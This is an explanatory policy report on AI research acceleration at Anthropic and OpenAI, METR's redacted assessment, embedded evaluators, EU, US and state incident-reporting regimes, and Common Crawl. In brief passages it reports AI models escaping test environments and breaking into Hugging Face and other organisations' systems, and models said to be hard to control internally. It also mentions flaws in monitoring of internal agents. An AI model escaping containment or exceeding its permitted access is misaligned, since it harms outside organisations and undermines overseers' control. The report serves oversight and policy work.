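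In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount.

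The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of it on work that staff now do 12 times as fast and half on waiting for experiments to run. The first half shrinks to about 4 hours and the second stays at 50, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If the accelerated work had taken 30% of the original time, the project would go 1.4 times as fast, and at 80% it would go 3.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

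Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and rarely did it alone. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although there were "signs of life". METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

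METR says it could be wrong in either direction. It may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to cases where the index understated real-world improvements. In the other direction, the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later progress look fast.

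Thezvi reads the findings as a sign that AI could be fully in charge of its own improvement in less than a year, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. That goes well beyond what METR measured. A doubling in benchmark scores, mostly with people directing the work, is worrying enough to justify close tracking, but we can't use it to predict when AI will no longer need their direction.

One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and arranged for a colleague without one to review that person's work. Few people have the skills for this kind of assessment, and the companies they assess want to hire them, so such conflicts are likely to come up again.

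### Models that the public can't use

Outsiders who chart only released models can easily miss an acceleration. Thezvi writes that the public scores were consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump and progress then continued at its old speed. He had always doubted this, and he thinks it no longer fits the data once the internal models are included.

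Suppose scores have been rising by one point a month, and a model in April scores five points above that trend. In April, nobody can tell whether the jump was a one-off or the rate has doubled to two points a month. A model finished in October should be five points above the old trend in the first case and 11 points above it in the second. The unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training between July and October, so they provide the later data points that a public chart lacks.

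The successive estimates for Anthropic show the effect. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it had data from newer unreleased models. The difference between the last two is well within METR's margin of error, but a higher estimate makes sense if the rate was still rising.

Anyone who adds internal scores to a public chart should date all the models the same way. If the chart plots public models by release date and internal models by the date their training ended, progress will seem to have sped up even if it hasn't.

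Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published in early November, at least three months later. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months. This only roughly indicates the gap between unreleased and public models, since an unreleased model may be no better than a different model that customers can already use.

Companies can also use more computing power on each task. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, points out that company staff can run models at a scale other users can't, so they can get more from even the same model. Comparing only released and unreleased models would miss this part of the gap.

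Mathematical results give the public some firmer evidence because they are easier to check than a staff survey. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic announced in October that an internal Claude model had found, without human input, the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. But the companies choose which successes to announce, and the public can't tell from a proof how many attempts it took or whether a released model could have found it with the same computing power.

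Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

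The Axios report fits METR's findings about Anthropic, and it is some of the only evidence of this kind about OpenAI. But it is much vaguer than an assessment because it doesn't quantify "far more powerful." Employees who talk to reporters may also be more worried than those who don't. If companies start to keep their best models to themselves, public benchmarks will show slower progress while the gap between internal and public models grows.

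### The argument over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything in it that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) summarizes the redactions before presenting any findings. METR could share its main conclusions freely. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic removed included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

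In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that METR's main worry is that AI development may speed up dangerously, and that full publication would increase that danger by showing every competitor how to achieve the same speed-up. He added that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

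Anthropic could also point out that the right to redact made the access possible. A company that expects its training methods to be published will probably not show them to anyone, and the public would then have neither the evidence nor METR's opinion of it.

METR doesn't want the public to have to rely so heavily on its judgement, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit the pieces together. Other experts might well interpret the evidence differently, but they can't do that, or compare it with what they know from other companies, if they never see it.

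Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a more general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She objects that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature given the state of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that someone could simply confirm or refute. Unlike an accountant, who checks a company's books using rules that other accountants know, an AI evaluator often has to make up the rules during the job, and other researchers can't improve them without seeing how the evaluator did the work.

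METR has the stronger argument on the need for more readers, and Anthropic on the danger of giving everybody the details. Anthropic could address both concerns by letting a second evaluator, or a government body with good security, read the full 100 pages and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. Readers would still depend on other people's judgement, but no longer on one organisation's alone. Thezvi goes further and wants the US Congress to obtain the complete report.

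The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why outside review is useful. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

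The public sentence was technically consistent with that estimate, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

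METR could tell the public about this because it had read both versions. It had done something similar in March with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged that report's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on private evidence. Marking these places is good practice because it at least shows readers what they have to take on trust. However, METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

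### Evaluators with a desk

On 15 October 2026, while the assessment was still going on, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a METR team working with access like that of employees. The company wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, and it says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement, so the assessment's heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

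Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what was redacted.

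NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, instead describes these as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR needs to see the architecture, even if it can't write about it, to judge whether a new design explains a jump in performance. Otherwise, it has to take Anthropic's word.

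METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

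OpenAI announced its own scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, two research organisations that study how models work and what they do. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's published terms give METR more than OpenAI's give any single assessor. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything inside an AI company, while Anthropic has limited itself to particular categories, at least for its top two tiers. Delays can also matter a great deal, because a finding about a model may be of little practical use once the company has replaced it. But OpenAI has started with four organisations that can all publish, so another may notice if one of them misjudges something,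 provided their scopes overlap.

METR has inside access to both companies, which puts it in an unusually good position to compare them. Companies' fear of leaks is also most understandable in METR's case, because it now knows the secrets of two direct competitors. In the spring it avoided comparing companies, and it may well do so again.

Getting even these terms took some effort. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

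Evaluators also need to be able to confirm that a company has acted on their findings. After METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems. METR hadn't verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny. A three-week visit is too short for this follow-up, but evaluators who stay at the company could do it.

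Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The daily work is quite similar, since both involve sitting among the staff and reading internal documents. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, which banks can't do with their inspectors.

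## What governments are told, and the case for a single clearinghouse

Unlike METR, governments can require companies to hand over information. The European Union and three US states have laws that require this. The US federal government and the UK rely mainly on voluntary agreements, even though most of the leading developers are American.

Two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026 show how the reporting channels differ. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had misconfigured Claude's environment and left it connected to the internet.

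### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will, which can be before training ends.

These notifications should give the Commission better compute figures than any public database has. Under the Act's preamble, the figures include computing power used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which outsiders usually miss. The Commission's guidelines say estimates should be accurate to within 30%, whereas estimates with Epoch AI's highest confidence label can be off by a factor of three. But the Act only requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, not their compute figures.

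Developers must also keep technical documentation covering the model's size, training time, computing power, energy use and test results. On request, they have to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary of the training data but has no right to the rest.

Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns these duties into specific steps and deadlines. Signatories send the AI Office a risk report on each model, normally by the time of release, and publish at most a summary.

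The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

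Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, calls the supervision before August very cooperative. The break-ins are a harder test of that cooperation. The Commission sent each company two requests about them and received the replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had described an investigation as already under way, but it was referring to those requests.

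The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who agrees that the exemption covers tests that stay contained, but not a model that gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected the official's reading, the AI Office would have a much weaker claim to information about unreleased models, which are the ones the public knows least about.

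### Washington

The main federal testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares AI rules, lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The last three signed in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CAISI has no general duty to publish its results.

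In June the president ordered a framework under which companies can give the government early access to their models. This too was voluntary, and by September the White House still hadn't published it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had written to ask for its release.

The government can be much more forceful than these arrangements suggest. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who aren't US citizens, according to CSIS. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an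 advocacy group, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Officials presumably learn much from companies in such disputes, but no rule determines what they ask for or later publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026, is a single page of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December they agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

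| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Put basic company standards for the safeguards into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

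The auditors must be hired by a deadline but have none for finishing their work. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits whose results can't be compared. The internal team reports to a committee of the company's own board. The Accord could improve safety inside the six companies, but it does very little to inform the government or the public.

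Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force that is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force has until early February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

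### California, New York and Illinois

California has the most detailed reporting law in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers above that revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must publish a report on each new model when it is released.

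California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Any such threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability as companies learn to do more with less computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and how much computing power it uses when it runs.

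Other reports go confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The larger developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal channels that regularly cover unreleased models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the office. A company that has done no new assessment has nothing to summarise.

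All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The deadlines differ from those in the EU's code and in New York:

| Channel | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
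| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

SB 53 may not require such a report for the Hugging Face break-in, though it seems an obvious case. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The emergency office told the site that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had let in, who had agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew.

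So an AI agent can break into another company's systems during a test without clearly triggering the country's best-known AI incident law. This looks like a mistake in the law's design. Exempting evaluations makes sense when a model misbehaves in a sealed environment, because the test is meant to find such behavior, but not once the model has reached computers outside that environment.

The public will see little of what California collects. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state's emergency office, Cal OES, must send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. The law doesn't give Cal OES a programme for testing models, so the office has to rely heavily on what companies write. Members of the public can also report incidents through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

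*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's approach of collecting evidence first, because governments risk writing bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. It also accepts that California needs better ways to assess models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

California is already moving in that direction. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September that set up a framework for independent audits and a state register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes further recommendations his government made in November, which are still proposals and include wider incident reporting,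 mandatory outside oversight and the power to shut down a model in an emergency.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office will publish a yearly report. An early version of the bill required outside evaluations, but lawmakers removed this requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Illinois kept such a requirement in its law, SB 315. If the law survives any federal challenge, Illinois could have better-checked information than either of the larger states.

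### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if it contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important. Unlike a confidential report to California, an S-1 is public.

Anthropic's S-1 filings, made before its stock market debut in November 2026, contain facts that outsiders would otherwise have had to guess. The 2 November version gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Outsiders can use the commitments figure to check estimates of the company's plans, but they can't work out the size of a training run from it, because the commitments cover many years and include the cost of serving customers.

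More surprisingly, Anthropic wrote in its amended filing of 10 November that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had already considered something similar plausible, but Anthropic had now made its own statement in a document with legal consequences.

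California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for poor reporting, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If that revenue stayed at the same level for a year, the EU could fine the company up to about $2 billion.

Securities law is a patchy way to track AI because it covers what matters to investors. A company may not have to disclose a dangerous ability it discovers in an unreleased model, at least until that ability threatens the business. A very large company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, can also treat something as minor when a smaller company would have to disclose it. A company that hasn't sold securities to the public may not have to file at all.

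The SEC seems unlikely to add special rules for AI disclosure soon. Its investor advisory committee recommended guidance on how existing disclosure rules apply to AI, with up to a year for companies to prepare. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned against detailed requirements for every new thing that affects a business.

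### Bodies that have to ask

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testers. It examines whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they might escape human control, and how well their safeguards resist attack. It has no legal right to see a model, so companies give it access by agreement, sometimes before release.

The institute publishes some results in useful detail. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also reported that this was easier because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Readers can therefore judge how far the result applies to a real company. But the institute has no duty to publish its findings, and a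 developer can decline to take part.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause serious harm. If one company finds a new way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try the same method on their models. The public sees the Forum's general papers on safety methods, but not these exchanges.

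Competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading companies have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they work together against security threats, including Chinese competitors stealing and copying their models. It proposes that companies regularly release open-weight models in return for this protection. Congress could just as well ask them to give a public body the information they share with each other.

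The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, assesses published research and other available evidence and makes its conclusions public. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries. The report's experts can't require companies to answer questions, so what they know about secret models depends largely on what companies and evaluators choose to release.

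### How close any of them comes

None of the existing bodies collects, checks and shares information as fully as a clearinghouse would:

| Body | Coverage | Power to obtain information | Ability to verify | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers that sell models in the EU | Strong, backed by fines | Can test models, but has only just started enforcement | List of models with systemic risk |
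| CAISI | Five developers | None under its agreements | Tests models before release | None |
| California's emergency office | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Incidents and risk summaries | Weak | Yearly combined report |
| New York's new office | Large developers, from 2027 | Incidents and safety plans | Untested | Yearly report |
| SEC | Companies with publicly traded securities | Strong, for matters important to investors | Strong on finances, weak on AI | Most filings are public |
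| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | None | Strong | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Whatever members have agreed to share | Limited | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Published research worldwide | None | Expert review | Publishes its full assessment |

The AI Office comes closest to being a single clearinghouse. It has the widest legal reach, and it can compare developers' answers because it sends many of them similar questions. It also has the right to check those answers by testing a model. However, it has no duty to share the results beyond a list of names.

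The Accord isn't in the table because it creates no central body. It will probably produce six audits by auditors the companies choose themselves.

Sharing between the existing bodies would help, but each receives information under its own promise of secrecy. California's emergency office can't assume that a developer's summary matches what the developer told the AI Office, and it may not be able to check. SB 53 does let the state accept compliance with any federal incident rule that is at least as strict, instead of demanding a second report.

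### Proposals for fuller reporting

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, published in August 2026, has the most detailed plan for reporting to a central authority. It covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file a confidential report every quarter on how much of their AI research is done by AI, and would report any major change within four business days. The idea comes from the SEC, which requires listed companies to report quarterly and give quick notice of important events.

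Americans for Responsible Innovation wants numbers that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI working on its own and the share of that AI's output that people review. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a company's training software in a week and staff examined 200 of them, the company would report a review rate of 2%, and an examiner could recount it from the company's records. The blueprint would accept employees' estimates, such as a guess that AI has made someone 12 times as productive, only as a supplement because nobody can check them that way.

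Government examiners would inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. The authority would publish a yearly report on the whole industry, and companies would publish summaries of their safety, testing and oversight work. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from the same group that would let the federal government see more of AI's role in building new models, while Clayton's task force was considering its own recommendations.

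Other proposals focus more on the public. In 2025, METR considered what companies should share about their models' risks, and Charnock and colleagues later drew up their list for internal models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that developers publish a list of a model's "key ingredients" and contribute anonymised incidents to shared databases. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for companies to share trends in research automation publicly and for Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

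Money is a constraint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI tests before a model's release. CAISI couldn't block a model under that proposal, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed CAISI would do little more than briefly delay releases. The institute also warns that settling definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

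Congress hasn't passed a federal AI law, but there are many drafts. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June with sections on disclosure and outside audits. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released the draft, which would also require incident reports and block state laws on model development for three years. Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, would require independent evaluation and override some state laws, according to AFP.

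Replacing state laws with a federal one could bring a clearinghouse closer, since companies would report to one place, but it could also leave the public worse off if the federal law is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation sensibly proposes that companies could meet a state requirement by complying with the federal rule only if that rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

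A central body could be private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a model based on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. Such a body could probably pay technical staff more than a government office can. But it would also depend on the industry it supervises, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of brokers.

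Some proposals are international. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers a commission to build expert agreement on risks and a stronger organisation that would set standards and might monitor compliance. The commission is fairly realistic, and the International AI Safety Report already does much of its work. The stronger organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It would need access to private companies in the United States and China, and neither government has shown much interest in granting it.

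### Objections and replies

The strongest practical argument for a central body is that it could use one company's accident to warn the others. Punto Informatico reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. If a badly configured test environment can let a model reach the internet at one of them, others may have the same fault. A body that received every report could alert them within days. It could also see whether such incidents were becoming more common, which can't be done reliably by counting press reports.

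Security experts might reasonably object that a collection of secrets from every leading developer would attract thieves. The danger depends on what the clearinghouse holds. A thief who stole the quarterly reports proposed in the blueprint would learn how far each company had automated its research, which is valuable, but wouldn't get a model or the instructions for building one. Examiners can test models on the developer's own computers and leave the most sensitive records there. The examiners would still need good security, as the August attack on METR showed.

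Even careful publication could help competitors, because the industry is so small. Suppose five companies report how much of their research computing goes to AI working on its own, and the authority publishes an average of 40%. A company whose own figure is 60% can work out that the other four average 35%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. The authority could publish ranges or wait several months, though old figures are less useful in such a fast-moving field. This risk is a good reason to be careful with public totals, but it doesn't justify keeping the figures from the government.

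*Capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to prevent. People with the necessary skills often move between these organisations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them acted improperly, but an examiner who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it leniently.

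Under the blueprint, companies would pay private examiners through a government fund rather than directly, no examiner could depend too much on one client, examiners would rotate, and rules would limit staff moves between examiners and developers. These protections would help, but strict limits on future jobs make it harder to hire people with expertise.

Politicians could also misuse a central body. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, AFP reports, and later restricted the company's models. A company in that position may worry that the government will use a frank report against it. Clear legal limits and quick access to a court would reduce this risk. Under the blueprint, an emergency order to stop a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

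A single authority can also make mistakes, which everyone who relies on it would then repeat. The AI Index already has this problem on a small scale because it copies its model counts from Epoch AI. The best reply is to centralise only the reporting, with one body receiving the data and several qualified teams examining it. In the final phase of the blueprint, two accredited examiners would check each type of risk at each company, one chosen by the company and one by the government. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

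The most difficult objection is that reporting rules can reward companies for knowing less about their models. Two companies might have equally dangerous models. One tests its model for months, finds the danger and has to report it. The other runs a few easy tests, finds nothing and files a clean report. Regulators and customers may then treat the careful company as the more dangerous one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect companies from being penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and would punish those that lie or fail to keep records. This would reduce the advantage of companies that test carelessly, but not eliminate it, because an honest report could still lead to closer examination and stricter reporting duties. Requiring every company to run the same minimum tests would reduce the advantage further, and examiners could repeat a sample of those tests to identify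 companies that hadn't tested thoroughly.

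## How open web archives become training data

Reporting rules mostly cover what a model can do and how its developer uses it, rather than the text it was trained on. Outsiders can still trace part of that text because many developers start from the same free archive, Common Crawl.

Common Crawl is a California nonprofit that runs a *web crawl*, an automated download of large numbers of web pages, about once a month and gives the results away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007 after leaving Google, which he feared could become a "monopoly of innovation" because it had so much data. He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of crawl that only search engines could afford. His family foundation still provides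 most of the money. Common Crawl had one employee around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and now has about 18.

### What one crawl contains

*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical month. Between 7 and 20 August, the crawler saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. The compressed raw files take up 85 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), but the plain text extracted from them takes up only 6, because most of a web page, by size, is code. October's crawl was similar at 2.16 billion pages, down from 2.61 billion in October 2025, according to Common Crawl.

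The crawler can't visit everything, so it ranks domains by *harmonic centrality*, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to them:

H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other domains y

Here d(y, x) is the fewest links someone has to follow to get from domain y to domain x. If 100 domains link directly to a site and another 1,000 are two links away, the site scores 100 + 1,000/2 = 600. The crawler is more likely to include a domain with a higher score, and it takes more of that domain's pages. The software then raises the priority of new pages and pages it hasn't visited for a while, and works through the list until it reaches a monthly quota.

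Common Crawl chose that quota deliberately. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. The crawler rarely saves images or PDFs, and it takes only a sample of pages from each site, so even its copy of Wikipedia is incomplete. Facebook has long blocked it. The crawler runs on servers in the United States, so sites with several language versions tend to send it the English one.

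Common Crawl's staff reject the frequent description of its archive as a copy of the internet. When Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web it covers, another member, Henry S. Thompson, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". The answer was partly serious, because many sites generate pages on request, depending on the visitor's country or search terms, so the number of possible pages has no limit. Coverage of a single site is also hard to measure. The crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change, so a page can be missing from one month's crawl and still be in the archive (Common Crawl, 2026).

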